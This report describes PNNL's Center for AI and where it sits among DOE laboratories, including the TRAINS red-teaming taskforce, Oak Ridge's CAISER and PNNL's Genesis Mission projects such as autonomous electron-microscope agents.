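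The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, on the basis of a national security memorandum that Biden had issued in October. The taskforce was formed to test advanced models for risks in areas such as nuclear security, biological security and cyberattacks. Its members were to develop tests together and carry out "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten participating national laboratories, including PNNL, Oak Ridge and the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia).

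In PNNL's December 2024 article, Jessica Baweja, one of PNNL's representatives on the taskforce, said she hoped experts would evaluate models before companies released them. Nathan Hodas, the other representative, hoped the tests would show which safeguards new systems needed. Neither described a test that PNNL had already carried out for the taskforce.

TRAINS continued after the change of administration. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which took over the taskforce. As of May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The update doesn't include test results or describe each laboratory's contribution. Some results may be too sensitive to publish, since a detailed account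 of how a model helped with a weapons question could be dangerous.

PNNL has continued to work on the reliability of AI since the revocation. The center's news page, for example, has an April 2025 item from PNNL on uncertainty in AI model training. The most detailed results come from PermitAI, whose team published scores, expert checks and known weaknesses. The 2023 order had also encouraged AI for permitting, and that work grew after the revocation because the new administration wanted faster permits too. PNNL's next opportunity to publish comparable evidence is its control-room tests with AWS for the power grid, which Corley had used to explain why assurance mattered.

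## Where does the center fit among the Department of Energy's laboratories?

The 17 DOE laboratories divide AI work largely by the equipment and expertise they already have. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee run DOE's two "leadership" computing facilities, which give scientists time on very large supercomputers. DOE plans to support several AI supercomputers at the same two laboratories, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a large AI project on nuclear energy in which Penn State is a partner.

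PNNL has no leadership computing facility. PNNL (2026) lists its distinguishing strengths as chemistry, Earth sciences, biology and data science. The laboratory also has a large group working on the power grid, and its experience with uranium and plutonium goes back to the Manhattan Project. In most of these fields, AI needs new measurements as much as computing. A model can't learn how a little-studied microbe grows until someone has grown it under many conditions, and PNNL has the instruments and staff to do that.

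The Center for AI coordinates this work only within PNNL. Other laboratories have their own AI centers, and ORNL opened one in the same year.

### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

ORNL founded the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in 2023 to address threats already present as governments and industries adopted AI. The center grew out of an ORNL research initiative on AI for science and national security. ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the center's purpose as finding, analyzing and reducing the risks in AI systems, from small devices to the largest supercomputers.

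The PNNL center is much broader than CAISER. If a team built a model that uses sensor data to predict power grid failures, a CAISER researcher would study how an attacker could feed the model false readings, or whether it would break down under extreme conditions. The PNNL center would be more likely to help the team get computing time, advise them on which data they may use, and train the engineers. PNNL researchers also study attacks on AI as part of AI assurance, but they do so in their own departments, alongside many other kinds of work.

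The two centers also differ in form. ORNL presents CAISER as a research center with its own subject, while PNNL called its center a "virtual research hub". CAISER's subject does have some breadth. In GovCIO Media's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI*, its director, Edmon Begoli, highlighted both security assessments and TinyML, the development of very small, energy-efficient models.

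Outsiders can judge CAISER by the weaknesses it finds and the defenses it develops, while a hub that mostly helps other people's projects is harder to judge. But Corley wanted to bring together PNNL's scattered AI work, and a security center like CAISER would have done little to achieve that.

### The DOE offices behind the center

The center began with links to two parts of DOE. One was Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), the Office of Science program that supports supercomputers, networks and computing research. ASCR remains a major source of support for AI at the laboratories. The administration requested $1.10 billion for it in fiscal year 2027, about 1 percent less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

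The other was the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which PNNL had planned to work with on secure and trustworthy AI. The Biden administration created this office to pull together the 17 laboratories' work on important technologies and use that work to inform policy, according to Latitude Media's *The Department of Energy is reorganizing*.

DOE renamed the office the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps during a reorganization in November 2025 (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*). It also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that this new office might take over some of the renamed office's earlier functions, but DOE did not answer the outlet's request for clarification. It is therefore unclear which office, if any, inherited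 the plan to work with PNNL on trustworthy AI.

The new office's main job is to oversee the Genesis Mission. It received no money in fiscal year 2026, and DOE asked Congress for $1.2 billion for 2027. Hill Heat reported that the House's spending bill had left it unfunded by June 2026. The Senate was still deliberating when IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* described the request. Much of the money would go toward supercomputers at other laboratories, so PNNL would benefit mainly by using them.

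### Working with other laboratories before Genesis

Two weeks before it announced the center, PNNL introduced itself in *Joining Forces for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as a founding partner of the Trillion Parameter Consortium. Dozens of laboratories, universities and companies formed the consortium to build trustworthy AI models for science, eventually with a trillion parameters. This goal was much more ambitious than that of PNNL's own Mega AI project. Neeraj Kumar, a PNNL chief data scientist, led the laboratory's part. He argued that DOE had the computers to train the consortium's models and that PNNL could contribute reliable data in climate science, biology, materials and chemistry.

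The laboratories also tested companies' AI models. In March 2025, PNNL reported on the AI Jam, where laboratory scientists tried frontier models, the most capable available. Its story included a photograph of Corley speaking on stage. The best models have improved so much since then that the scientists' assessments would no longer be a good guide to what AI can do for them.

### What the Genesis Mission connects

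President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It is meant to join DOE's supercomputers, AI systems, quantum computers and scientific instruments into one platform. The goal, according to DOE's statement in PNNL's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. DOE did not explain in the statement how it would measure either.

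A microscope at one laboratory and a supercomputer at another usually have separate software, data formats and access rules. On a shared platform, an AI agent could read the microscope's results, run a simulation on the supercomputer and propose the next experiment, without a scientist having to move files between the two laboratories.

PNNL's largest roles are in these projects:

| Project | Purpose | Who leads it | PNNL's part |
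|---|---|---|---|
| Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) | Build AI models for science | Argonne | Corley is deputy director |
| American Science Cloud | Connect data, models and computers | ORNL | Leads the integration of commercial cloud services |
| OPAL | Link automated biology laboratories | Four laboratories share the work | One of the four |
| AI for the power grid | Help grid planners and operators | National Laboratory of the Rockies | Core technical contributor |
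| ACMAS | Automate the study of nuclear materials | PNNL | Leader |

The center's closest personal link to Genesis is through ModCon, an ASCR award on which Corley is co-principal investigator. Rick Stevens of Argonne leads the consortium, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*. Nathan Hodas, who leads PNNL's Generative AI investment, co-leads ModCon's work on the basic AI capabilities its teams share, according to PNNL's *Genesis Mission*.

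In one early ModCon project, seven laboratories began developing AI agents to help operate and design particle accelerators. The people who run these machines rely on logbooks, manuals, old simulation code and the memory of experts who eventually retire, and the agents could draw on all of this knowledge. The work has since won a larger Genesis award, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. PNNL lists Malachi Schram, who also leads the development of ARCADIA, as its researcher on the project.

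### Automated biology and the power grid

The Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL) links PNNL with Argonne, Berkeley and ORNL. Each lab has different equipment for studying living things, and OPAL is meant to let scientists use all of it as a single distributed laboratory. PNNL's main contribution is the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), which automates experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. Some of these microbes can make useful chemicals and fuels, but they are awkward to study because the equipment has to keep air out.

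DOE has commissioned AMP2, which has begun operating. PNNL (2026) described it as the world's largest automated system for experiments of this kind and reported that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks won a $4.6 million contract in 2024 to help design, build and install it. PNNL has also broken ground in Richland on a larger facility, the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability. *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that outside scientists will be able to use the facility's automated tools for free.

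Chris Oehmen, a technical lead for OPAL at PNNL, wants AI to translate between data from different instruments. A mass spectrometer measures the masses of molecules, for example, while a gene sequencer reads DNA. His team wants a scientist to be able to ask a question about one kind of data and get an answer in terms of the other. Oehmen also expects AI to help with conflicting goals. A researcher working alone might look for the temperature at which a microbe grows fastest, even if a small change in temperature would kill it. An AI agent with data from many experiments could look for conditions where growth is both fast and stable.

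PNNL has a smaller role in the grid project. Argonne and ORNL are co-leads under the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and PNNL is one of six other laboratories supporting them. As of February 2026, the team planned to train a model on grid control data, records of past problems and the results of stress tests. Grid operators would then test whether it helped them plan, forecast and make decisions. Marcelo Elizondo, a technical lead for PNNL's team, said that operators sometimes have as little as three hours to review data and make important decisions in electricity markets. "We're hoping that AI models can be useful" for such tasks, he said.

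### ACMAS: a microscope that chooses its next image

Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS) is the clearest case of PNNL leading a Genesis project in its own specialty. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, wants to replace old manufacturing methods with faster ones. Before it can use them, scientists have to show that the resulting materials behave like the old ones. This requires examining their internal structure in detail, but PNNL's microscopists have been able to examine only a few samples a year.

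ACMAS uses scanning electron microscopes, which make images of a sample's surface. AI agents run the microscopes with little or no human help. They collect images over a large area of the sample, analyze them, use the results to decide what data to collect next, and repeat.

Suppose the first images of a uranium alloy show mostly regular grains and a cluster of dark particles. A fixed program would keep imaging the sample at the same magnification. The ACMAS agents could return to the cluster for closer images, then search for similar particles elsewhere and spend less time on areas that look ordinary. The scientists would then have more time to work out what the particles mean for the alloy's strength or aging.

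PNNL had automated parts of this process before. Its *Microscopy for Nuclear Energy Materials* describes AutoEM, an electron microscope platform that uses machine learning to collect and process images faster. With the few-shot microscope of 2021, a person still had to supply examples of what to look for. ACMAS is meant to have the software make more of the choices.

Aaron Luttman, the project's senior advisor, said PNNL had processed fewer than 10 samples of one of its most important uranium alloys in the previous three years. He expects PNNL to analyze 10 every three months by the end of the project. At that rate it would finish 120 in three years, more than 12 times as many as before. Luttman also said the weapons program needs speeds "orders-of-magnitude" faster, so an increase of slightly more than one order of magnitude might not be enough.

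PNNL announced the target in February 2026 without reporting a trial of the complete system. Staff still have to cut and polish each sample, and radioactive samples need special handling. If preparation takes most of the time, faster imaging will help much less than the target implies. The agents' choices of where to look also need checking, because the agents could miss a rare defect they have not learned to recognize. A good test would have the agents and human experts examine the same samples independently.

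### The July 2026 awards

On 22 July 2026, DOE selected 278 projects from its first open call for Genesis proposals. PNNL (2026) announced that day that it was involved in 42 of the Phase I selections and would lead 16 of them. Those 16 are almost a fifth of the 87 projects that DOE laboratories will lead (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

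PNNL did well compared with other laboratories that announced their totals. Berkeley Lab leads 13 projects and ORNL nine, though each is a partner on 30 or more others. Los Alamos National Laboratory leads seven, according to its *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026). Winning proposals shows only that reviewers liked PNNL's ideas, not that the ideas work.

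PNNL's Phase I projects closely match its older strengths. By November 2026 it had listed 45, about ten of them on clouds, rain or weather. Several others dealt with nuclear waste, which has been a problem at the neighboring Hanford Site since the years when it produced plutonium. PNNL researchers will also work on geothermal energy, molten salt reactors and the control of quantum computers. Few of the projects aim to improve AI for its own sake.

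Most of the awards are small. Phase I projects can receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, according to Electric Energy Online (2026), which published DOE's call for proposals. At those rates, the 16 that PNNL leads would total $8 million to $12 million, including any money that goes to partners. Each would still be two to four times the size of PNNL's average LDRD project. DOE also warned that selection did not commit it to provide funding, since it still had to negotiate terms with each team.

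Even a project that started on the day of the announcement would run until April 2027. Phase I teams are supposed to build a working example of AI in their research and test whether it speeds up discovery or improves predictions. Successful teams can then compete for Phase II awards, which the call set at $6 million to $15 million over three years.

PNNL's November list also included three Phase II projects, all led by other institutions. One of them, the Argonne-led AI4HPC, aims to use AI to update the large, old programs that scientists use for simulations. It has a particularly useful plan for testing whether its new system helps. The researchers will attempt each task with and without the system, under the same conditions, and compare success rates, time, cost and the amount of human help needed. They will also check that the updated programs still give scientifically correct answers.

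### The center's part in Genesis

On the center's main page, PNNL says the center has a "partnership" with the Genesis Mission and lists PNNL's contributions to the mission, including work on environmental cleanup and quantum systems. It does not credit the center there with winning or managing any of those projects. When PNNL announced ACMAS, OPAL and the grid project in February 2026, it mentioned the center only in Corley's job title. It did not mention the center in its July announcement of the 42 awards.

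The center may still have helped teams with their proposals, and PNNL would have little reason to mention that in a press release. Corley's position in ModCon gives the center an early view of the models and tools that other laboratories are developing. But ModCon chose its leaders from several laboratories, and his position is not evidence that the center itself has a formal role.

Genesis could also take over some of what PNNL created the center to provide. DOE has promised the July winners access to AI models, agent-building software, and supercomputers across the laboratories. The center's own access to computing will matter less to these teams, which may have more use for someone in Richland who knows the national platform and can help a chemist or a cloud scientist start using it.
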